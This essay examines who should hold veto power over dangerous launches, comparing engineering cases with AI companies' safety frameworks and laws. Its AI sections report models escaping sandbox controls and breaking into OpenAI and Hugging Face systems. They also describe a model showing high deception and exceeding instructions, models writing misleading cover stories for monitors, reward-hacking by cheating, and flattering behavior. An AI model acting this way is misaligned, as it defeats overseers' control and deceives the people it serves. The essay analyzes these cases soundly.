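Davis found another arrangement at Amoco, an oil and chemical company, which used hazard and operability reviews. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. A small team of designers, operators and safety specialists goes through a plant's drawings one section at a time. For each pipe or vessel, the team asks what would happen if the flow stopped, was too high, or went in the wrong direction, and asks similar questions about temperature and pressure.

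A team reviewing a reactor that needs cooling water asks what happens if the water stops. If the reactor could overheat and burst, they check the drawings for an alarm or an automatic shutdown. If there is neither, they record the problem and who must deal with it. A company can then refuse to build until every recorded problem has an answer. Nobody has to take a stand, because the purpose of the review meeting is to raise objections.

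The method works best while the plant is still being designed, when adding a valve costs little. Once the plant is running, the same change may mean stopping production for weeks. The plant keeps running while people argue about the change, so a manager who does nothing in effect overrules the team.

Amoco's refinery in Texas City had an old vent stack that released vapor into the open air instead of sending it to a flare, which would have burned it safely. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, staff proposed removing such stacks in 1991, but the budget did not include money for it, and in 1997 Amoco replaced this one with another of the same kind. BP took over the refinery when the companies merged. In 2005 liquid fuel erupted from the stack and caught fire, killing 15 workers.

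### What vetoes cost

The Starliner decision extended Wilmore and Williams's stay in space from about eight days to about nine months, and two other astronauts lost their seats so that the pair could return. NASA delayed Artemis II twice in 2024, partly to study the heat shield. Delays in medicine can hurt more people. The FDA studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and found that 62% of the shortages followed manufacturing or quality problems. Stopping production was surely right in many of those cases, but patients still went without their medicine.

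People with a veto may also use it to protect themselves. A Qualified Person who releases a bad batch could lose the right to do the job, while rejecting a good batch mainly costs the employer money. The employer's displeasure at needless rejections may partly offset this incentive. It is hard to know how often good batches are rejected, because patients never take the rejected medicine and so its safety is not tested in use.

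It is hard to tell why a veto goes unused. Managers may fix problems early because they expect a refusal. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said there were no formal dissents over Starliner in August 2024 because there was not yet a decision to dissent from and most people wanted more data. Worse, the Boeing survey suggests that people may avoid refusing because they fear for their jobs. A company can find out which reason applies by asking its engineers anonymously, as Boeing did, and can then act on the answers.

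### Which features seem to matter

The arrangements that worked best made stopping the default. A batch of medicine stays in the warehouse until somebody signs its release, and Starliner's crew stayed on the station because NASA was not confident in the thrusters. Rocha's colleagues, however, had to persuade somebody to act, and Columbia would return to Earth whether or not they succeeded.

Access to evidence seems almost as important. NASA's engineers could test a thruster on the ground in 2024, whereas Rocha could not get a photograph and the FAA did not know about the simulator test. Anyone given a veto should therefore be able to order tests and see the results. It also helps if refusing leaves an alternative, such as another way home or another batch next week.

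The benefit of independent pay is less clear than the Columbia board supposed. Boeing's employees suffered from depending on their employer. Qualified Persons also depend on their employers but seem to manage better, perhaps because the law gives them a personal duty and a regulator can punish them for neglecting it. NASA's technical authorities had separate funding but did not keep a crew off a spacecraft with unexplained thruster failures.

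These conclusions are tentative because they rest on a handful of cases, most of them well known because something went wrong. The industries also differ too much to tell how much of the result came from the veto. A drug maker's quality staff may decide on hundreds of batches a year, while NASA launches only a few crews, so even a very bad system for approving launches could go years without an accident. A better comparison would count the objections that engineers raised, or considered raising but didn't, before flights and releases that went well, but investigations usually happen only after a failure.

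## Who decides on training and release in AI companies

An AI company faces a decision like the Challenger launch at three points in a model's life. First it decides whether to start training the model, or to continue training after something worrying has happened. Then it decides whether its employees may use the model in their work, and finally whether to offer it to the public. The largest companies have published safety frameworks, which are rules they mostly wrote themselves on the tests and safeguards that must come before these steps.

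The first two decisions matter even if the company never releases the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule that covered only public release would not have applied to that model.

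### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, sets out the company's main rules on who decides. Employees test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews the results and the safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of that version, the group's recommendations can range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protection. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

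The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which is also how Mason described Lund's role at Thiokol. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group, so its members can't delay a release by withholding their advice.

The board committee has more power on paper. Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on terms that included letting the committee halt a release even if it was within the company's own risk thresholds. The following month, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee, would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

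OpenAI described the three stages separately in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring a model, because it can't yet count on the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intended). Once employees start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a big change in risk, so it tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it before employees start using it this way.

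Working staff make some decisions to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert if the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Lund said had always been the case before the night of the teleconference.

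An incident the next month suggests that the rule is hard to follow. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the work, according to 日本時事新聞. If the alert was of the most urgent kind, the staff took far longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI can now cut off a research model within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so the time people take to decide matters much more than the time it takes to carry out the decision. After the incident, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

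Later in September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a grading system rewards its successes. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an argument from evidence like the one British regulators demanded from offshore oil companies after Piper Alpha. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on the rules. Unlike an oil company, which has to justify its safety case to a regulator, OpenAI would largely judge its own.

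Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. They can also propose that OpenAI make a safety incident public, and the group decides if people disagree. Thiokol's engineers had no similar right to propose disclosure. These rights are useful, but an employee who thinks a release is unsafe can't delay it.

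It has also become less clear who combines the estimates. In July 2026 OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that no single team now assesses all the risks together. Specialists may well understand their own subject better than a general team did. But the Safety Advisory Group now has to notice when two moderate risks add up to a serious one, and it depends on what each specialist reports.

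### Anthropic

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the right safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and this officer jointly decided whether the company could continue training a model or release it, after considering comments from staff. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Because the officer's approval was necessary, the officer had something close to a veto, but was not independent in the way the Columbia investigators wanted NASA's engineers to be. Jared Kaplan, who took the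 post in 2024, was one of Anthropic's founders and its chief science officer.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. The new version drops the general promise to pause. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic would delay a model only if its leaders thought the company was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training while others carried on.

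This is the prisoner's dilemma that Davis thought engineers could solve with a shared convention. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its first policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones, and several did. But most of them kept some freedom to respond to their rivals, and a promise to stop gives little assurance if each company may do what the others do. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully add to the danger.

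Anthropic has replaced the promise with regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for outside reviews of these reports, covering how the company selects reviewers, what they can see and when, and what a review must contain. Reviewers have no power to stop the company from training or releasing a model, though their findings can embarrass it.

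The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This is more than Thiokol offered its engineers, but the anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, not for objecting to decisions that comply with it.

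### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind publishes less about who makes its decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and the company's own teams test models against these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would explicitly determine whether a risk was acceptable. Before releasing a model that has reached one of the most serious levels, the company reviews a detailed argument that the risks are manageable. It extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

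Google (2026) says that a committee called the Launch Review forum approves the release of models. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework had named three councils that might review its plans when a model came close to a dangerous level. A committee can bring together people who know about different risks, but it's harder to hold to account than a named executive. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed several changes in the 2026 version but called the new governance section thin. It also criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

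METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta and xAI. Under Meta's 2025 framework, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, with help from other specialists when needed. A leadership team then approved the model, asked for more tests or demanded further safeguards. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons and loss of control. It also noted that the law protected employees who warned government agencies of an imminent threat to the public.

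The first table lists who does what. An asterisk marks an arrangement from a 2025 framework, which the company may have changed since. "Unclear" means the rules described above don't settle the point.

| Company | Who estimates the risk | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | How staff can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Specialist teams | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board | Report breaches; propose that an incident be made public |
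| Anthropic | Its own teams, with outside review of some reports | Unclear | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer* | Unclear | Report breaches anonymously* |
| Google DeepMind | Its own teams | Unclear | Launch Review forum, for releases | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Research and product teams* | Other specialists, when needed* | A leadership team* | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Warn government agencies* |

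The second table compares the three decisions at the companies with the most detailed rules.

| Company | Starting or continuing training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extra safeguards for the most dangerous models; staff expected to pause after an unexplained alert | Safety review first; unclear who gives final approval | Second safety review; chief executive or a designated person decides |
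| Anthropic | Delay if the company is ahead and the risk is significant | Risk reports cover some internal models | Risk reports cover released models |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Review before large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | Review of the most capable models, then approval by the Launch Review forum |

The rules are clearest about public release, although a model can do damage before then. One reason may be that a release is a single event with a date. Training goes on for months without anyone having to approve each day of it, and internal use can grow gradually from a few researchers to the whole company. As with Columbia, these risky activities continue unless someone stops them.

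### What the law adds

By late 2026 the European Union and California had both turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

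The safety chapter has the most detailed legal guidance on who should do what. A company assigns oversight of the risks to its board or another suitable body, and responsibility for managing them to senior executives. Someone else who does not run the business activities that create the risks has to support and monitor this work. The company may go ahead with developing, using or releasing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. It has to report the worst incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

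This separates the people who monitor a risk from those who profit from taking it, much as NASA separates its technical authorities from its projects. But the company still judges whether its own risks are acceptable, and the people who monitor those risks have no veto.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) divides responsibility between companies in the group. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the risks for EU purposes, while OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. When a named company has a legal duty, a regulator knows whom to fine. It is less clear how directors in Ireland could stop a training run in the United States, though they might be able to keep a model off the European market.

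The same document is vague about who accepts the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is within acceptable levels, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and OpenAI refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for more on who approves it. The document is clearer about reasons. OpenAI has to record why it considers the risk acceptable and any foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail. A similar record would have helped Thiokol. If someone had written down in 1985 that the case for flying rested on launches at 53°F or warmer, the forecast for January 1986 would have automatically reopened the question.

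California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures they follow the framework. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

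SB 53 also protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. De George required much more before an engineer had a duty to go public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and inform their directors every quarter.

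The protection has two gaps. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may not count as one of the protected employees. And the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so someone worried about a smaller danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower laws. The law would protect the job of an engineer in Boisjoly's position if he went over his managers' heads, but it would not require them to heed his warning.

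The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but the state's labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

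### GPT-6.1 Astra

The most public test of these procedures involved OpenAI's Astra models. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI also said that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

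OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI paused this work because it could not rule out a danger, whereas Kilminster had supported launching even though the data were inconclusive.

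On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a report published earlier that day in *The Wall Street Journal* that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. It also did worse than earlier models on deception.

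Jain explained the decision, but it is not publicly known who made it. Under the framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated would have been responsible for it, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The board committee could also have intervened. The Next Web noted that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision either.

Outsiders therefore can't tell from this episode how much power OpenAI's safety staff have. They may have persuaded Altman not to go ahead with a release he wanted. Or he may have needed no persuading, because the Hugging Face break-in meant that another failure would badly damage the company. Either way, a manager with the final say seems to have accepted bad test results and given up a planned launch, which counts in favor of letting managers decide. But if he had overruled his safety staff, the public might never have heard about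 it.

The decision also covered only release. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions can do harm inside a company too, and Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both internally and for users. Under the three-stage system, letting employees use a model is a separate decision with its own review.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision, which Jackson called seemingly unilateral, but argued that a private company should not have been the one to make it. This is the third view of who should decide, applied to AI. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm do not work for OpenAI and had no say in the decision.

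### Hurried tests and overruled testers

Other decisions at OpenAI had the opposite outcome, and several are on record because employees talked to journalists or the company published its own account.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such tests, but nobody asked it to approve this one. When *The New York Times* asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used it without the board's review.

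OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 more closely resembles the Challenger teleconference. *The Washington Post* reported that safety staff had about a week to run the company's recently introduced tests for catastrophic harm, because its leaders had already chosen a launch date. Some staff felt pressured to rush. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process," and said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

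OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, though it recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team partly supported this, saying that the tests were complete and met the requirements, but that squeezing them into a week was not the best way to do it. This is good evidence that safety staff were hurried, but not that anyone overruled them. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence that a week was enough.

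The pressure seems to have continued. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers now had only days to examine new models, while one person who had tested GPT-4 remembered having six months. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains some of the change. But the same report said that GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, and a faster version of the old tests might not find a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

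The clearest case of OpenAI rejecting its testers' judgment came later that month. OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o that scored well on its standard tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to a new model before launch to see how it behaves, thought it felt slightly off. They had no measurement to support this, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

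OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its published account, the company said it had made "the wrong call" in choosing the positive results from users over the testers' impressions.

Like Boisjoly, the testers were experienced people who had noticed something that the available numbers did not measure, while those who wanted to go ahead had better-looking data. Far less was at stake than at Thiokol, but OpenAI's managers had less excuse for their choice because they had little to lose by waiting. The company promised that in future it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely.

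## Where the line should fall in AI training and release decisions

The testers whose doubts OpenAI set aside before its GPT-4o update knew a lot about how AI models behave. But Davis based engineers' special claim over safety on their membership of a profession that has agreed to put the public's safety first, not on knowledge alone. People who build AI models can make the same claim only if they belong to such a profession.

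### Whether AI developers are engineers

Many AI developers have "engineer" in their job titles. Davis argued in 2011 that software engineers belong to a different profession from engineers, and he still thought so when he reprinted the argument ten years later. Engineers have to take courses about the material world, such as chemistry and statics, while software engineers learn how to organize the design of complex programs. Under their codes of ethics, engineers must put the public good first, whereas software engineers are supposed to "moderate" their own interests and those of employers, clients and users with the public good.

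The difference between the codes may be smaller than Davis suggested, because the preamble to the software code also makes public health, safety and welfare the primary concern. A course in statics would not help anyone judge whether a model deceives its users. Davis's argument from convention depends on whether people in an occupation can count on one another to refuse dangerous work.

Many AI researchers trained as scientists, so in Davis's comparison of engineers with chemists, they more closely resemble the chemists. Under the American Chemical Society's code, chemists should serve the public interest and care about health and safety, but these duties do not rank above their others. A chemist may therefore treat danger as one consideration among several. Davis quotes a chemist who would never take money from the military but presented this as a personal choice: "We all draw our line in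 the sand at whichever place is comfortable." Similarly, one AI researcher may resign over a training run while a colleague in the same job carries on, and neither has broken a rule of their occupation.

Nobody needs a license to train or release an AI model. Davis did not think licensing mattered much, since "even dogs are licensed", and many American engineers in industry have no license either. But a person who signs off on a decision has something to lose if they hold a license, as a Qualified Person at a European drug maker does.

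The lack of agreed standards is a bigger problem. Johnson could reject the unsafe valve because it fell below a specification that other engineers accepted. The closest equivalent for AI models is a company's safety framework, which the company writes for itself and can change when it likes.

AI developers could still form a profession with a stricter code. The first major American engineering code to require engineers to hold safety paramount appeared only in 1974, and other societies soon copied it. Scientists can accept such a rule too. The Chemical Institute of Canada, which admits both chemists and chemical engineers, requires all its members to defend "the primacy of public well-being". Davis pointed out that this rule binds only people who join. An AI developer who found a similar rule inconvenient could leave the society without losing their job.

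For now, Davis's argument for giving engineers the last word on safety does not extend to AI developers. The public depends on developers to notice dangers that outsiders can't see, but it depends in the same way on any manager who knows about a danger. If someone at an AI company is to have the authority to stop a model, the company or the law has to give that authority to a particular position.

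### Technical people on both sides

The familiar contrast between engineers, who put quality and safety first, and business managers, who put revenue first, is a poor guide to an AI company. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) repeats this contrast, but at an AI company the person who wants to release a model and the person who wants to wait may have the same degree and have worked on the same research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 was also a founder of the company and its chief science officer. A rule that "the engineers decide" would not settle who makes the decision at such a company.

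Staff on both sides may also own shares. Anthropic's stock began trading in November 2026, so its employees can lose money if a launch fails, whichever team they work for. Shares may not always encourage haste, however. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by paying the people who sign off on safety entirely in cash.

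### The parts of a release decision

A decision to release a model contains several smaller decisions, and no single group is well placed to make all of them.

| Part of the decision | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How often the model hid an action from its user | The company's testers |
| Adequacy of testing | Whether the tests would catch a model that behaves well only when watched | The testers, with outside reviewers |
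| Limit on risk | The highest rate of hidden actions that anyone may accept | A public body, or the company in advance if no such body exists |
| Remaining risk | Whether to accept the danger left after safeguards | The people exposed or a public body acting for them; managers may always refuse |
| Timing | Whether to release in March or May | Managers, once the model is within the limit |

Testers cannot say whether they have done enough tests until they know the limit. Suppose a model completes 300 tasks without once disobeying its instructions. If it really disobeyed in 1% of tasks, the chance of such a clean record would be

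0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a model completes 300 tests without disobeying, that is fairly good evidence that its rate of disobedience is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 tests without disobedience. Which of these rates is low enough depends on how much harm one act of disobedience could do and who would suffer it.

The calculation is also valid only if the model behaves in tests as it will in use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a model does this, 30,000 clean tests may show very little about how it will behave in use. Deciding how far to trust the tests takes experience with such models, and a manager without it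 should not overrule the testers on this point.

The same division works for starting a training run or using a model internally. But while customers can turn down a released model they distrust, outsiders usually don't know that a company is training a model or using one privately. Hugging Face could not have refused to take part in OpenAI's tests. The case for having a public body set the limit is therefore at least as strong before release as after.

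### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic has had outsiders review its risk assessments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and one by METR. It later gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a February version and a revised March version, and promised to update its review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion.

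In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier estimate.

If the same evidence can support either rating, a manager who hears only the rating learns little. Someone who hears that outside experts reviewed a report might also assume those experts cleared the models. The person deciding therefore needs to see the evidence and the reviewers' reasons.

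An estimate like this also goes out of date. Mills reported that by late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic's estimate for July is not evidence that models trained since then are safe, just as the shuttle's flights at 53°F or above were not evidence that launching at 29°F was safe.

### Staff who doubt the strongest models

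Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. She reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were.

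OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic is right about internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But it said only that it might hold back, so the decision stays with its managers, which is what worried the staff.

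Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff. Alarmed employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" gives a firmer number. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it to ask the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). This request is milder than calling a particular model unsafe, so the letter does not confirm Mills's account, but it does show that concern about the pace of AI development is common among the people doing the work.

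Others have left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety. He spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

These employees disagree with one another about what to do, so giving "the staff" a veto would not settle much. A vote would also include people who have never studied the model. One better idea from Davis's work is to wait for more information when competent people still disagree, as the companies he studied preferred to do.

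Davis also wrote that if well-informed engineers cannot agree on whether a safety improvement is worth what the public would pay for it, they should find a way to let the public decide, perhaps by asking the government to rule on it or by starting a public debate. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did something close to both.

### When AI systems do part of the research

Trained people exercise engineering judgment, but people now do less of the work behind it. In *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) describes a stage in which AI does most of the experiment design, coding and grading of results while people supervise, and he thinks AI companies have reached it. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models did much of the finding.

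Models may be worse at judging research than at doing it. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for passing tests, and Mills reports that more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. A model trained this way could learn to produce results that convince its graders but might still be a poor judge of whether a safety test had measured the right thing.

If an AI system writes the tests, runs them and summarizes the results, the person who approves a release may have read only the summary. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that engineers undermine their own responsibility when they delegate judgment to AI, because an AI tool cannot be a moral or legal agent. It adds that they may do so unintentionally, under pressure of time or cost. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), most of the participating software developers wanted a named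 person to be accountable for decisions in an emergency. One wrote that "a computer should never make a management decision", because nobody can hold it accountable.

The person named to sign for a model's safety needs to be able to check the work. That person should read some of the raw test records, chosen at random and not by a model, and should be able to defend the conclusion without relying on a summary. This takes time, and people will be more tempted to skip it as AI systems get faster.

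It makes sense for a company to let AI systems raise alarms and halt work, but not give permission to continue. If a monitoring system wrongly stops a training run, the company loses some hours, but if it wrongly approves one, other people may be hurt.

### Whether holding back only lets a rival go first

Executives at AI companies often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He wanted AI companies to slow down but not stop.

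Suppose a company's new model has a chance *a* of causing a disaster. A rival's model has a chance *b* if the company holds back, and *c* if the company goes first. When these chances are small, the total danger is about *b* if the company holds back and *a* + *c* if it goes ahead. Going ahead is safer only if

*a* + *c* < *b*, or *a* < *b* − *c*.

If *a* is 1% and *b* is 3%, the company's release would have to bring the rival's risk below 2%. The company can't justify its release just by saying that the rival will release its model anyway, because two dangerous models are usually worse than one. Davis's example of two engineers is different because the same dangerous job gets done whichever of them agrees.

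A company therefore has to explain how going first would make its rival safer. One way would be to attract customers who would otherwise have used the rival's model. Amodei offers another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a leading company publishes its safety methods and others copy them to attract customers and staff. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this.

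This is a plausible way for a careful company to influence its rivals. But Amodei also admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, which would raise *c*. And much of the influence he describes comes from being careful and successful over several years, so a single delay seems unlikely to destroy it.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic evidently thought it could remain competitive despite the delay. OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models for a time, and said the pause set it back against competitors. So a company can hold back for a few weeks and still compete, although neither case shows that it could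 do so for a year.

Rivals may also be more willing to slow down than the argument assumes. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that no new laws had followed by 2 December and that there was no real enforcement. A company that doubts its rivals' promises has a stronger reason to want a law that binds them all than to release a model that its own testers consider unsafe.

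Foreign rivals are harder to deal with, since an American law would not bind a Chinese company. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If he is right, they could delay by a few weeks or months and stay ahead, but a much longer American pause would need an agreement with China.

Predicting what a competitor will do is a business and political judgment, not an engineering one, and a company that would profit from going ahead is badly placed to make it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar point about Amodei's September essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares at the time. A company that wants to rely on such a prediction should have to persuade someone outside the company.

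### A disputed release

Suppose an AI company wants to sell hospitals a model that looks after their computer systems. Months ago, the company decided not to release the model if it took and hid an unauthorized action in more than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Testers have now run 2,000 tasks and caught the model doing this once.

The head of product, who has a doctorate in machine learning, says that this is half the permitted rate. The head of testing replies that even if the true rate were 1 in 500, twice the limit, 2,000 tests would find at most one case about 9% of the time. She also suspects that the model sometimes recognizes a test, so she wants four more weeks. But a rival plans to release a similar model in two weeks, and the hospitals' current software has a security hole that the new model would fix.

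If technical staff have the last word on safety, the head of testing refuses to approve the model, and its release is delayed by four weeks. She is right that the evidence does not yet show the model is within the limit, and the hospitals' patients don't know about the problem and cannot protect themselves. But she may know little about the security hole, and patients could die if criminals used it to shut down a hospital during the delay. Being the only expert also can't justify her authority, because the head of product understands the tests as well as she does.

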